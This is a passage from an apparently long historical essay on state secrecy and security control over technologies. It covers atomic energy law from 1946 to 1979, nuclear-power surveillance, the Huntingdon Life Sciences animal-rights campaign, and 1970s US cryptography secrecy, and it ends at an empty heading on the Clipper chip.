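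Then the public learned of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, had defected in September 1945 with more than a hundred documents. The Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King, kept the matter quiet to avoid spoiling upcoming talks on nuclear arms. In February 1946 the American journalist Drew Pearson revealed the spy ring, and King announced that Canada had detained suspects. Gouzenko's documents named Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked on the wartime atomic project, as one of the sources.

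Historians disagree about who told the press. Wellerstein holds that Groves leaked the story, and that it served to wreck the campaign against secrecy. Molinaro (2017), in *How the Cold War Began ... with British Help*, notes that earlier historians generally blamed J. Edgar Hoover of the FBI for the leak to Pearson. He argues from British files that British officials probably arranged it because they wanted to force King to act and feared that Americans would blame Britain for May. A British memorandum of October 1945 had raised the possibility of an "inspired but unofficial leakage to the press". He admits that the individual responsible is still unknown, and more than one official may have talked to reporters.

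If Groves leaked the news of the spy ring, an official was using it against the scientists, but if the British leaked it, their reasons had little to do with McMahon's bill. Either way, the scientists' warnings did not create the spy ring, and the news would have alarmed Congress even if *One World or None* had never been published.

### From free dissemination to Restricted Data

The spy story changed the Senate committee's approach, though its members had been more cautious than the scientists from the start. In March the committee accepted an amendment from Senator Arthur Vandenberg to create a military liaison board, which Groves had urged, according to the Nuclear Museum. The original version would have let the board involve itself in anything it judged relevant to national defence. The scientists and their allies protested, and a compromise in early April limited the board to military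 applications. This was the last important change to the bill that their campaign won.

They did not make a similar effort over information. The committee's April revision changed the title of that section from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information" and dropped the distinction between science and technique. A new opening passage of the U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) made every other aim subject to "the paramount objective of assuring the common defense and security". The committee also invented a new legal category, Restricted Data, which covered all data on:

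- the manufacture or use of atomic weapons;
- the production of fissionable material;
- the use of fissionable material to produce power.

The definition of Restricted Data excluded only data that the commission decided it could publish without harming defence and security. Normally, a document becomes secret when someone, such as an army officer, decides that it should be and stamps it. Restricted Data was secret from the moment someone thought of it until the commission released it. Officials and lawyers later called such information "born classified" or "born secret". As Quist explains, it did not have to belong to the government. A person with no security clearance could work out something about bomb design at home and then have no legal right to tell anyone.

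Wellerstein considers the Act's Restricted Data category a worse outcome for secrecy than the May–Johnson bill, which would have let a commission classify documents much as the army and navy already did. He attributes the category to the Gouzenko scare and several awkward drafts, and says no one fought it because the scientists' movement had lost momentum. Its members wanted Congress to pass something that did not put the military in charge.

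The Senate passed the bill on 1 June 1946. In the House of Representatives, conservatives called it a liberal plot to give the secret of the bomb to the Soviet Union. They proposed returning the whole project to the army for five years and requiring a unanimous vote of the commission to release any Restricted Data. McMahon's committee, now defending the scientists' side, defeated most of these amendments or removed them in negotiations between the two chambers. The bill survived one crucial vote by nine votes. It still required FBI investigations of everyone with access to Restricted Data and allowed death or life imprisonment for the most serious offences.

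| | May–Johnson bill (October 1945) | McMahon bill (December 1945) | Final Act (August 1946) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Part-time commission that could include officers | Full-time civilian commission | Full-time civilian commission |
| Role of the armed forces | Strong | No formal place on the commission | Liaison committee for military applications |
| Fissionable material | Government control | Government monopoly | Government monopoly |
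| Information | Commission classifies it on the military model | Basic science free, some technical information restricted | Secret by law until the commission releases it |

Wendell Furry, a Harvard physicist who had lobbied Congress for civilian control, called the bill "terrible but not as bad as it might have been" in The Harvard Crimson's *Furry Fears Military Control in Atomic Bill*. He complained that the commission had to give the military committee all its information while the committee could keep its own files closed. He also objected that the armed forces could still make atomic weapons if the president agreed.

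### Did the scientists' appeal to fear backfire?

The historian Paul Boyer, in *By the bomb's early light*, gave the best-known argument that the scientists' campaign helped their opponents. The scientists had tried to frighten Americans into accepting international control. When that hope faded, Boyer argued, people were still afraid, and politicians could direct the fear at the Soviet Union and use it to win support for American nuclear superiority, policies that most of the scientists opposed.

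Boyer's argument is persuasive about public mood because it explains how an audience can accept half of a message. A reader who believed that there was no defence against the bomb, but not that other countries would soon have it, had good reason to want the "secret" protected. The argument explains the 1946 Act less well. Officials already knew from Hiroshima and Nagasaki that the bomb was powerful, and the reasons on record for the secrecy clauses were espionage and gaps in the Espionage Act. Congress was moving towards openness in December 1945, when the scientists' campaign was already at its height, and turned back towards secrecy after the spy story broke. The dates don't rule out Boyer's explanation entirely, because *One World or None* appeared only weeks before the April revision, but nobody seems to have found evidence that it led any senator to vote for Restricted Data.

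The break with the Soviet Union explains more. Distrust of Moscow was already common in Congress when the May–Johnson bill was before the House. Time's *In a Locked Room* reported that when a senator proposed outlawing the bomb, many doubted that the Soviet Union would ever consent to inspection. In February 1946 the diplomat George Kennan sent his "Long Telegram" from Moscow, arguing that the Soviet government saw itself in permanent conflict with the West. A few years later, the political scientist Edgar Furniss wrote in a review of a book on the Act that only a sudden change in Soviet policy would allow America to fundamentally revise its preoccupation with security.

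Stalin's government built its bomb in complete secrecy, without any public movement of atomic scientists to provoke it. Britain also began a secret weapons programme, and Wellerstein notes that nuclear information there falls under the general Official Secrets Act. State control of the bomb therefore did not depend on American protest. However, the legal form it took in the United States, with a special category of information that is secret from birth, does need an American explanation.

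The scientists may have contributed to that form by accident. If Congress had passed the May–Johnson bill in October 1945, it would have settled the law four months before the spy story broke. By delaying legislation, the scientists gained a civilian commission but left the question of secrecy open until the story broke, a much worse time to settle it. This differs from the first route because it does not require any official to have believed their warning. An earlier law might not have stayed milder, since Congress could have amended it as soon as the story broke.

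On balance, the campaign reduced the militarization of atomic energy but did little about its centralization, which most participants accepted. It also failed to prevent stricter classification. The victory for civilian control was narrower than it looked, because the commission inherited a weapons complex and was responsible for checking its own safety.

In August 1948 the commission lifted restrictions on mathematics, instruments and work in the physical and biological sciences that did not involve fission, weapons or the heaviest elements. But physicists still could not openly study uranium or plutonium, or develop reactors. Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, an official history of the commission, describes the anger of Louis Ridenour, who had campaigned for McMahon's bill and written an essay for *One World or None*. In the spring of 1948 he told the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal,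 that its leaders were too reluctant to offend ultraconservatives in Congress and the armed forces.

By then scientists were abandoning public organising. Physics World's *Atomic secrets and the red scare*, a review of a book by the historian Jessica Wang, credits that organising with their victory over military control. As anticommunists began to treat scientists as a security risk, they retreated to private negotiation and achieved much less. This resembles the second route, but it came after the state had taken control of the technology, so it helps explain why secrecy lasted rather than how it began.

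### Industry and the Act of 1954

The first large loosening of the 1946 act's controls came from people who wanted to sell electricity. By 1953 private companies were pressing for access to reactor technology. That December, President Eisenhower offered to share the peaceful uses of atomic energy with other countries in his "Atoms for Peace" speech at the United Nations. Congress replaced the 1946 act in August 1954. Critics of secrecy had long wanted greater openness, but by then industry and the president wanted it too, and it served American foreign policy.

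Opposition to the new bill instead concerned its rules on patents and electric power. *A-E Bill Recommitted* (1954), an August newsletter from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that these objections led the Senate to send the bill back for further negotiation. Some legislators complained that the state was giving up too much, and feared that a few companies would take control of a technology the public had paid for.

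The new Act let companies build and own reactors under licence, and the commission soon set up permits that gave them access to secret information for commercial use. Previously, the commission could publish data only if doing so would not "adversely affect" defence and security. Congress changed the test to whether publication posed an "undue risk", which allowed the commission to weigh a small danger against a benefit. But Congress left the definition of Restricted Data almost unchanged, so information that fell under it was still secret from the moment it was created.

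Control could also tighten again without any protest. Around 1960, American companies became interested in the gas centrifuge, which enriches uranium by spinning it. The commission feared that centrifuges would allow other countries to make bomb material cheaply in small, easily hidden plants. It first allowed companies to do research under permits, but later in the decade it asked four of them to stop, and they complied. The technology's military value is enough to explain this change.

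### The Progressive case

In March 1950 the commission had also persuaded *Scientific American* to censor a forthcoming article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. At the commission's request, Quist writes, the magazine removed several sentences and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed.

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly in Wisconsin, refused a similar request. Howard Morland, a journalist with no security clearance, had worked out the main principles of the hydrogen bomb from open sources and interviews. He and his editors opposed nuclear secrecy and wanted to show that it excluded citizens from decisions about weapons but did not stop determined people from finding the essential ideas. The government sued to stop publication. American courts very rarely allow such prior restraint, in which the state forbids publication in advance instead of punishing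 it afterwards.

Goodale (1979), in *'Born Classified'*, written for the *New York Law Journal* while the case was under way, explained how unusual the government's theory was. Under this theory, officials had to show only that the article fell within the definition of Restricted Data and that the publisher had the knowledge the law required. They did not have to show that anyone had classified the information or that Morland had obtained it from a leak. In 1971, James Goodale had helped the *New York Times* defeat an attempt to stop it publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

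This time the government won at first. In March, federal judge Robert Warren issued a preliminary injunction, holding that the possible spread of hydrogen bombs justified an exception to the usual protection of the press. The order kept Morland's article out of print for about six months. In September a newspaper published a letter by Chuck Hansen, an amateur researcher, with much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* printed the article that autumn.

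No higher court ruled on whether information can be born secret, so Congress's 1946 rule survived the government's defeat. The attempt to suppress Morland's drawings also drew attention to what the government wanted to hide. *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, a Physics Today review of Wellerstein's book *Restricted Data*, raises the possibility that officials gave the secret away by making that attempt.

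Morland and Hansen provoked the state into using its most extreme power over nuclear information, and made that power look hard to enforce. It is less clear whether they also loosened secrecy. Wellerstein gives such deliberate challenges more weight than conventional efforts at reform. A reviewer for the Federation of American Scientists thinks he underrates the Openness Initiative of 1993 to 1997, in which Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary released large amounts of information. The reviewer calls it the biggest break in the history of nuclear secrecy since the Smyth Report. O'Leary began it two years after the collapse of the Soviet Union, when Congress's main stated reason for keeping the information secret no longer applied.

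## Protesters treated as the threat: nuclear power and animal research

In the 1970s, the argument over nuclear technology spread from bombs to power stations. Some critics of nuclear power argued that an industry running on plutonium would need so much protection that only a police state could provide it. Their prediction was close to the second route, in which officials protect a technology from people they consider dangerous. A generation later, animal rights activists in Britain used threats and violence against a research company until no commercial bank there would hold its account. The animal research case had many of the conditions the second route requires, so it is the harder test of whether states respond to attacks by taking over a technology.

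### The prediction of a nuclear police state

Ayres (1975) made the legal case in *Policing Plutonium*, a Harvard law review article. In the American nuclear industry at the time, the plutonium formed in reactor fuel stayed mixed with intensely radioactive waste, which protected it from thieves. The industry wanted to separate the plutonium and reuse it as fuel, a practice called recycling. Plutonium would then travel between storage sites, fuel factories and reactors in a form that one person could carry. The techniques for making a crude bomb were already public, so Ayres thought a lack of plutonium was the main thing stopping a private group from building one.

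Ayres expected the government to vet nuclear workers, because plants could account for their plutonium only to within 0.5 per cent, and a patient employee might steal enough for a bomb without anyone noticing. Congress had already authorised inquiries into workers' "character, associations, and loyalty" in 1974. Ayres also expected the government to spy on groups that might attack a plant. A report to the Atomic Energy Commission recommended planning for fifteen trained attackers, up to three of them insiders, and described infiltration as the most important kind of intelligence.

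If someone stole plutonium, the police would have to search whole districts, because instruments could not detect it from a distance. The government might declare martial law. Ayres doubted that the courts would resist, because judges had refused only five of 1,676 wiretap applications in 1971 and 1972.

This argument is mainly about the risk of theft, and opponents of nuclear power appear in it mainly as suspects. Ayres warned that employers might regard workers who criticised the industry as unfit to handle plutonium. The Kerr-McGee company in Oklahoma had already made plutonium workers take lie detector tests, with questions about union membership, conversations with reporters and "anti-nuclear activities". It gave menial jobs to those who refused. But Ayres acknowledged that two decades of nuclear safeguards had not seriously threatened civil liberties. He wanted Congress to weigh the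 danger to those liberties before it allowed plutonium recycling.

In *The Nuclear State*, the journalist Robert Jungk (1977) made the broader claim that there was "no fundamental difference between atoms for peace and atoms for war". He had coined the book's title in February 1977 at a rally against a planned reactor at Brokdorf in West Germany, according to *Robert Jungk's Stand Against Nuclear Energy*, a sympathetic account by the Robert Jungk Bibliothek, the library named after him. Jungk reasoned that radioactive waste needs guarding for thousands of years, so a country with enough nuclear plants could never relax its surveillance. He expected terrorism and fear of the atom together to lead states to merge their files on citizens into one warning system. He also expected the industry to look for signs of instability in its employees, including "an unorthodox life-style".

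The United States never fully tested Ayres's prediction, because it did not adopt plutonium recycling. President Ford suspended commercial reprocessing, the step that separates plutonium, in October 1976, and President Carter deferred it indefinitely the following April. Both acted mainly to stop other countries from using the same technology to make bombs. American plants still became more heavily guarded. Diamond (1981), a newspaper reporter writing in a New York law review, listed physical barriers, surveillance and, when necessary, deadly force. *The Setting* (1981), published in the same issue, complained that the authorities used infiltration against nuclear "terrorists", a term they defined broadly.

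Even without opponents, a nuclear industry can give a government reasons to claim emergency powers. Barton (1981), who had studied intensified safeguards and civil liberties in 1975, counted accidents as nuclear emergencies along with sabotage and terrorism. This makes it harder to attribute the whole security system to protest.

### Armed constables in Britain

Britain is a better test because it separated plutonium at Windscale in north-west England. In 1976 Parliament passed the Atomic Energy Authority (Special Constables) Act, which let the authority's police carry guns without individual firearms certificates. The Act also let them use their powers more than 15 miles from a site when escorting nuclear material or pursuing someone who had stolen it.

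The recorded reasons for the bill were terrorism and theft. According to Hansard, the official record of Parliament, the energy secretary, Tony Benn, said that terrorists might seize plutonium or hold the country to ransom with it. In the House of Lords, Lord Shepherd described the bill as a response to terrorism and other violent crime (Hansard, 1976). Neither minister gave protest as a reason when introducing the bill. One peer worried that terrorists might take advantage of a "civic disturbance", but he distinguished the disturbance from the attack.

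Supporters of the bill could cite real incidents. Breton nationalists had set off two bombs at a French nuclear power station in August 1975, and that December terrorists had taken hostages at OPEC's headquarters in Vienna. British nuclear sites had received 23 hoax threats since 1966. The member of Parliament for Windscale said there had been little public discussion of the sites' physical security until recently. The largest British protests against nuclear power came after the Act.

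The state already controlled the civilian nuclear industry before the Act. It owned the plants, the authority had run its own police force since the 1950s, and most Windscale workers had signed the Official Secrets Act. Benn described the change as giving civil material the same armed protection that military material already had. Ayres had predicted this kind of borrowing from military practice. In the Lords, the opposition's spokesman reported a police objection that soldiers should do any permanent guarding, but the government kept a civilian force whose chief constable answered to the authority, which answered to a minister.

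Public oversight was weaker than that chain suggests, because the standing orders on when constables could use their guns would go to the minister, not Parliament. Parliament later debated again how far the minister should answer for the force and its sub-machine guns (Hansard, 1976).

Benn excluded ordinary power stations because he thought their fuel would be much harder to steal. Terrorism was again the reason when Parliament extended the constables' powers to most civil nuclear sites in an anti-terrorism act of December 2001, three months after the September 11 attacks. The section on the constables, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Atomic Energy Authority special constables*, remained in force until a new Civil Nuclear Constabulary took over in April 2005. The 2001 act also made it a crime to disclose information that might prejudice nuclear security.

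Some critics also saw the prospect of more state control as a reason for restraint in building nuclear power. In September 1976 a royal commission chaired by the physicist Brian Flowers warned about the security measures that large-scale use of plutonium might require. A motion in Hansard's *Nuclear Energy* (1977) cited the commission's discussion of terrorism and sought an assurance before any decision that would create a "plutonium-based economy".

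### The bugging of Klaus Traube

Jungk's best example came within days of the Brokdorf rally. On 28 February 1977 the magazine *Der Spiegel* revealed that West Germany's domestic intelligence service had bugged the home of Klaus Traube. He had managed Interatom, the company developing a plutonium-producing fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, near the Dutch border.

Bahn, in a German thesis on the state's response to left-wing terrorism, explains why the service suspected Traube. He occasionally met Ingrid Hornischer, a left-wing lawyer who had defended a few terrorism suspects. Through her he had met Hans-Joachim Klein, who later joined a violent group and took part in the OPEC attack. The service also noted Traube's unconventional way of life, his profession and his brief membership of the Communist Party at 17. It followed him, opened his post and tapped his telephone. Then, on the night of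 1 January 1976, officers broke into his house, photographed his notebooks and planted a microphone.

On 2 February, before the bugging had finished, the parent company of Traube's employer dismissed him because he knew Klein. In its final report on the operation, code-named "Müll" (rubbish), the service said it had found no new grounds for suspicion. Traube said that he could not have caused a nuclear disaster by sabotage because none of the plants he could enter contained nuclear fuel. Officials later justified the bugging under a section of the criminal code that excuses an otherwise illegal act if it is necessary to avert an immediate danger.

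The recorded reason for Traube's surveillance was terrorism, and the surveillance was not a response to protest. Robert Jungk Bibliothek connects the suspicion to his growing doubts about nuclear power after he read *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report on resource depletion. But he was still running a reactor company when the surveillance began, and he openly opposed the industry only after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The affair supports Jungk's narrower prediction that people with access to nuclear plants would attract suspicion for their friends and private lives. Public oversight had some effect, though late. The interior minister, Werner Maihofer, who had not known the details of the bugging, defended it at first but resigned in 1978 after the scandal.

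German intelligence also watched protesters. Statewatch's *The "nuclear state" as "security state"* reports that the same service compiled a confidential dossier on the local movement before a waste shipment to Gorleben in the 1990s. Police had also used considerable force against demonstrators at Brokdorf. If surveillance of opponents naturally led to tighter state control of the technology, West Germany would have been a likely place for it to happen.

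Opponents gained influence over whether nuclear power would continue. The industry abandoned a reprocessing plant at Wackersdorf in Bavaria in 1989 after years of protest and rising costs. The Kalkar reactor never started, and Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023. In Austria, voters narrowly rejected the completed Zwentendorf plant in a 1978 referendum. Public opposition was not the only reason for these decisions, but the state did not prevent them by treating protesters as a threat.

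### Safeguards Information and the Mothers for Peace

The United States came closer to changing who could know about the technology. In June 1980 Congress gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the civilian safety regulator, power to restrict a new category of information called Safeguards Information. It covers details such as a plant's security plan and the location of equipment an attacker would need to disable. The information isn't classified, but only people who meet the rules' standard for trustworthiness and need it for their work may see it. The commission issued detailed rules in 1981.

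Theft and sabotage were again the recorded reasons. The law lets the commission withhold information only if disclosure could significantly increase the likelihood of theft, diversion or sabotage, and requires it to use the minimum restrictions needed. Congress also barred the commission from using this power to hide the routes and quantities of waste shipments, which protesters often wanted to know. The power was much narrower than the Restricted Data category of 1946.

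The San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a California protest group founded in 1969 to oppose the Vietnam War, had already raised the question of access when it challenged the licensing of the nearby Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. In 1977 an appeal board at the commission ruled that a qualified expert for opponents could examine relevant parts of the security plan under a protective order prohibiting disclosure to anyone else. This keeps information from attackers while letting someone outside the company and the regulator check the plan. The ruling came before the new law but did not necessarily cause it.

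After the September 11 attacks, the group asked the commission to consider what terrorists could do to a proposed storage site for used fuel at Diablo Canyon. The commission refused in 2003, arguing that the chance of an attack was too speculative for an environmental review and that a public review was the wrong place to discuss sensitive security matters. In 2006 a federal appeals court rejected these arguments, holding that secrecy might limit what the commission could publish but did not excuse it from studying the danger.

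The commission's staff then concluded in a short assessment that even a severe plausible attack would probably give the nearest resident a radiation dose below 5 rem, the annual limit for American nuclear workers. The commission did not publish the attack scenarios behind this conclusion. The Mothers for Peace asked for a closed hearing in which people with clearance could challenge the secret evidence. The commission refused, and in 2011 the appeals court held that the law did not require such a hearing.

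The group had therefore won the right to a study but could not check it. Commission inspectors could still see the evidence and order a plant to correct faults, so technical oversight continued. But residents had to trust the same agency that had first refused to examine the question. In 2004, the commission had also stopped publishing the results of its plant security inspections. Terrorism led to this greater secrecy, which the protesters challenged in court.

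### How campaigners drove away a company's banks

Huntingdon Life Sciences, based in Cambridgeshire, tested medicines, pesticides and other products on animals for outside customers. The campaign against it began with undercover film of its staff hitting beagles, which British television broadcast in 1997. In November 1999 activists founded Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty, or SHAC, to try to close the company.

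SHAC realised that a company able to withstand protests at its gates might depend on others that could not. It published the names and addresses of customers, shareholders and suppliers, then told supporters when a target had given in and which one to pursue next. Some supporters wrote letters, made telephone calls and demonstrated peacefully. Others sent hoax bombs, damaged homes and cars, and falsely told neighbours that an employee was a paedophile. In February 2001 masked attackers beat Brian Cass, the managing director, outside his home.

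For suppliers, abandoning Huntingdon was usually cheaper than protecting their own staff. The Royal Bank of Scotland stopped lending to the company in January 2001, and other banks would not take its place. An American investment bank rescued Huntingdon with a loan but later gave up its stake under similar pressure. In July 2001 the government arranged for the Bank of England, which normally serves the state and other banks, to give Huntingdon an account.

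Huntingdon's insurance broker, Marsh, dropped the company in December 2002. British law requires most employers to insure against injuries to staff, so the loss of cover threatened to shut the company down even though its laboratories were undamaged. The Department of Trade and Industry provided the insurance instead. The state was by then supplying two services that Huntingdon could no longer buy from private firms.

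The Huntingdon case fits the second route better than anything in the nuclear cases. No war or foreign rival explains the government's actions, and the government would hardly have opened a central bank account for a private laboratory without the campaign. But officials never took the route's decisive step. They did not take ownership of Huntingdon, direct its experiments, classify its results or give its work to the armed forces. The Home Office continued to license animal experiments under an existing 1986 law.

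The services gave potential leverage to ministers, who could threaten to withdraw Huntingdon's insurance. There seems to be no evidence that they used this to direct the company's research. They were concerned that activists might drive Huntingdon, and eventually other pharmaceutical research, out of Britain.

### New crimes in Britain and the United States

In July 2004 the British government published a paper on protecting people from animal rights extremists, in which it also stressed the importance of medical research to the economy. Parliament created two offences in the Serious Organised Crime and Police Act 2005. Section 145, which was aimed at SHAC's method, makes it an offence to commit or threaten a crime, or certain civil wrongs that cause loss, with the intention of harming an animal research organisation and in a way likely to make another person break or refuse a contract with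 it. Section 146 covers threats against people because of their connection with such an organisation. Both carry up to five years in prison.

Trespass that causes damage, for example, might normally lead only to a civil claim, but it could become a serious crime if the trespasser was trying to drive away a laboratory's supplier. People could still try to persuade a supplier peacefully to withdraw. The law gave one industry unusual protection, though ministers could extend it to others by order.

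The police broke up SHAC's leadership largely by using an older offence, conspiracy to blackmail. They arrested many of its members in 2007, and in January 2009 a court sentenced seven to between four and eleven years for that offence. It is therefore hard to say how much the 2005 offences contributed to the campaign's decline, which ended with SHAC's closure in 2014.

In the United States, the government described such activists as terrorists more openly. John Lewis, a senior FBI official, told a Senate committee in May 2005 that animal rights extremism and environmental sabotage were the country's leading domestic terrorism threat. This was a securitizing move that presented research companies and other businesses as among the things under threat. Congress accepted much of this argument, and in November 2006 it passed the Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act, which replaced a narrower 1992 law.

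The new act covers property damage and threats meant to interfere with an "animal enterprise", a term that includes farms, zoos and pet shops as well as laboratories. It also protects people and businesses connected with these enterprises, such as employees' relatives and banks. Congress excluded lawful boycotts and peaceful picketing, but opponents still feared that the terrorism label would discourage lawful protest. In 2014 a federal appeals court dismissed a challenge by activists because it thought the act did not prohibit what they planned to do.

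Prosecutors had again not needed the new law. In March 2006, eight months before Congress passed it, a New Jersey jury convicted SHAC's American organisation and six activists, mainly under the 1992 act. The 2006 act made some later prosecutions easier, but it left control of animal research with the same companies, universities and regulators.

Britain has since returned to the idea of protecting research as a national asset. In November 2025 ministers asked Parliament to add life sciences sites to the "key national infrastructure" covered by the Public Order Act 2023, arguing that the country needed such research to prepare for pandemics. Serious interference with infrastructure covered by the Act carries a sentence of up to a year in prison. The proposal describes laboratories in security terms, but the powers again apply to protesters.

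### What became secret and what became open

The British campaign did make some information harder to obtain. From April 2002, company directors at serious risk of violence could apply to keep their home addresses off the public register, a change Parliament made with Huntingdon in mind. The Companies Act 2006 later let all directors give an address for correspondence instead. It also let companies ask a court to block access to their shareholder lists when a request lacked a proper purpose. SHAC had used such lists to find its targets.

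Universities and suppliers took their own precautions. When builders resumed work on an animal laboratory at Oxford in 2005, more than a year after the original contractor had withdrawn, the university kept the new contractor's name secret. Many institutions avoided discussing their animal research at all. Some of this secrecy predated SHAC, since the 1986 law already made it a crime for officials to disclose information received in confidence, but fear of attack gave institutions a better excuse for not discussing their work.

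This silence hindered public oversight even though no official had classified the science. Home Office inspectors could still enter laboratories, and researchers still published in journals. But outsiders often could not learn which institution had done an experiment, under what conditions, or whether anyone had questioned the need for it. The film that began the Huntingdon campaign had come from an undercover journalist, which suggests that official inspection alone had not been enough.

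In May 2014, 72 universities, companies, charities and other bodies signed the Concordat on Openness on Animal Research. They promised to explain when, how and why they used animals, to talk to the press and public, and to report each year on what they had done. Some began publishing the numbers and species of animals they used and letting visitors or cameras into their laboratories. More than a hundred organisations eventually joined.

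The Concordat is voluntary and lets each institution choose much of what it makes public. Animal protection groups have complained that this favours reassuring pictures over full accounts of suffering. Still, it shows that secrecy after violence does not have to be permanent. The timing suggests that institutions became more willing to speak once the police had contained the threat, though they had also come to believe that silence was damaging public trust.

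### A fence around a wheat field

Switzerland protected its trials of genetically modified crops more literally. In 2005 voters had approved a moratorium on growing such crops commercially, but researchers could still plant them in approved experiments. In June 2008 about 35 masked activists broke into a modified wheat trial at Reckenholz in Zurich, a site of the federal agricultural institute Agroscope, and destroyed many of the plants.

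Security soon took up a large part of the budget. In a 2011 study of the wheat trials, Thomas Bernauer and colleagues calculated that every franc of research required another 78 centimes for security. Biosafety measures added 31 centimes and government supervision 17, bringing the total to 2.26 francs, about a third of it for security. The researchers considered their estimate conservative because it left out costs such as the time scientists spent answering opponents.

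Few university departments could afford this, so the government paid for a permanent protected site at Reckenholz, which opened in 2014. The site covers about three hectares and is fenced and under constant surveillance. Scientists from other institutions can run trials there. The authorities publish the permits, and anyone can find out where the site is and what is growing there.

The Swiss fence protects the research without giving the state control of it, since the researchers still choose their questions and publish their findings. But protection can unintentionally concentrate research. If only the state can afford a secure site, scientists who want to grow modified crops outdoors have a strong reason to use the state's land and follow its rules. For a technology with greater military value, that dependence could make it easier for the state to take over the research later, although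 the Swiss government has shown no interest in doing so.

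## Cryptography: opposition that loosened state control

The Americans who fought their government over cryptography, the science of making and breaking codes, wanted more of the technology and objected to the state's control of it. Nuclear power protesters and animal rights activists, by contrast, objected to a technology or to a way of using it. Taking charge of cryptography, as officials do with a technology in the first route, would only have given its advocates more to object to.

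The US government controlled cryptography long before anyone protested. After the Second World War, almost all serious American work on codes was done by the armed forces and, from 1952, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. Export rules classed coding machines as weapons. By January 2000 the government had given up most of its control over civilian encryption, making this the clearest case of opposition followed by less state security control.

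### Public-key encryption

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages had to share a secret key beforehand. In November 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way around this. In public-key encryption, each person has two mathematically linked keys. Anyone can use the public key to lock a message, but only the owner's private key will unlock it. In 1977 three researchers at MIT devised a practical version called RSA, which relies on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy but working out the primes from the result is very hard. The NSA feared that foreign governments would adopt codes it couldn't break, or learn from published research that their existing codes were weak. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, a history for the National Academy of Sciences,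 adds that the agency worried about American codes too, because some of its machines dated from soon after the Second World War.

### The Meyer letter and the secrecy orders

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which had published Hellman's work and was about to hold a conference at Cornell University. He warned that publishing papers on cryptography without government approval could break the arms export rules. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters at *Science* magazine discovered that he worked for the NSA. *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* (Johnson, 1998), the NSA's own history, states that the agency had been considering using the export rules to stop publication, but that Meyer sent the letter on his own initiative. A Senate committee also concluded that he had acted on his own.

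Stanford's lawyer told Hellman that he could legally publish, and that the university would defend him but could not go to jail for him, as Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) recounts in Stanford's alumni magazine. Two of Hellman's students had planned to present their own papers, but the university could more easily defend a professor, so in October Hellman spoke for them while they stood on the stage. The government took no action.

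In 1978 the government used a stronger power, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which requires the Patent Office to keep an invention secret if a defence agency says that disclosure would harm national security. The office imposed secrecy orders that year on an encryption device by George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee, and on a cheap voice scrambler by Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle. Davida faced up to two years in prison if he described his invention to anyone outside the government.

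The NSA was divided over the secrecy order on Nicolai's scrambler, according to the agency's declassified account, which is quoted in a reader's comment under Schneier's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021). The research and communications security branches thought the order pointless because the scrambler used techniques that were already public. The operations branch wanted secrecy, and the director, Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, chose to "err on the side of national security". The orders against Nicolai and Davida both caused an uproar in the press. The government withdrew Davida's in June 1978 and Nicolai's in October.

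In May 1978 Justice Department lawyers had also advised the White House that the arms export rules were unconstitutional where they required private scientists to get permission before disclosing their own ideas about cryptography. They thought a narrower system of review might be lawful. Inman disagreed with their opinion, and the public did not see it until a House subcommittee released it in 1980.

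In a report that December, the House Committee on Government Operations called the Davida order unjustified. It found no evidence for any claim that private ideas about cryptography were "born classified", as Restricted Data about atomic energy is. By then the NSA had cancelled 62 secrecy orders in one year and kept only seven, six of them on inventions more than 40 years old. Inman told the subcommittee that a board of senior staff now had to agree before the agency could seek a new secrecy order.

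### Inman's appeal and voluntary review

Inman had first considered a law that would have put cryptography under secrecy rules similar to those for atomic energy. His legal staff drafted a bill under which a new board could restrict sensitive information for up to five years, and anyone who disobeyed could be imprisoned. Johnson calls the draft "dead on arrival" because both Congress and President Carter's White House wanted to free American trade from Pentagon restrictions. Carter also gave the Commerce Department responsibility for encryption of civilian information, which started a long quarrel between the department and the NSA.

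Inman then tried persuasion. At the University of California, Berkeley, he and the faculty talked past each other for an hour, until the vice chancellor asked his colleagues what they would do if the admiral was telling the truth. In January 1979 Inman gave the first public speech by an NSA director. He asked researchers for a dialogue, but said the government might sometimes have to restrict very sensitive work.

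The American Council on Education, a universities' association, set up a study group that included the NSA's general counsel. In 1981 the group recommended a system in which participation and compliance would both be voluntary. Researchers would send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal, and the agency could ask for changes, deletions or a delay. An author who disagreed could appeal to a five-member committee, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.

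Davida alone voted against the plan, partly because he feared that a voluntary system would become compulsory, which it never did. By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers and raised security concerns about two, both of which it settled with the authors. Wallerstein notes that the agency still worried that a paper reporting a major breakthrough might slip through. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that the system lasted about a decade, then collapsed as the uses of cryptography multiplied.

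The NSA meanwhile relied on quieter influence. It persuaded the Office of Naval Research to consult it about grants. It had also helped evaluate the Data Encryption Standard, which the government adopted in 1977 for its unclassified data and banks soon used widely. The NSA wanted a 48-bit key, IBM's original design had 64 bits, and they compromised on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so the final standard had 1/256 as many as a 64-bit version. In 1979 Inman publicly called the claim of NSA tampering "totally false", a statement Corrigan-Gibbs considers misleading at best.

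### How the Clipper chip worked

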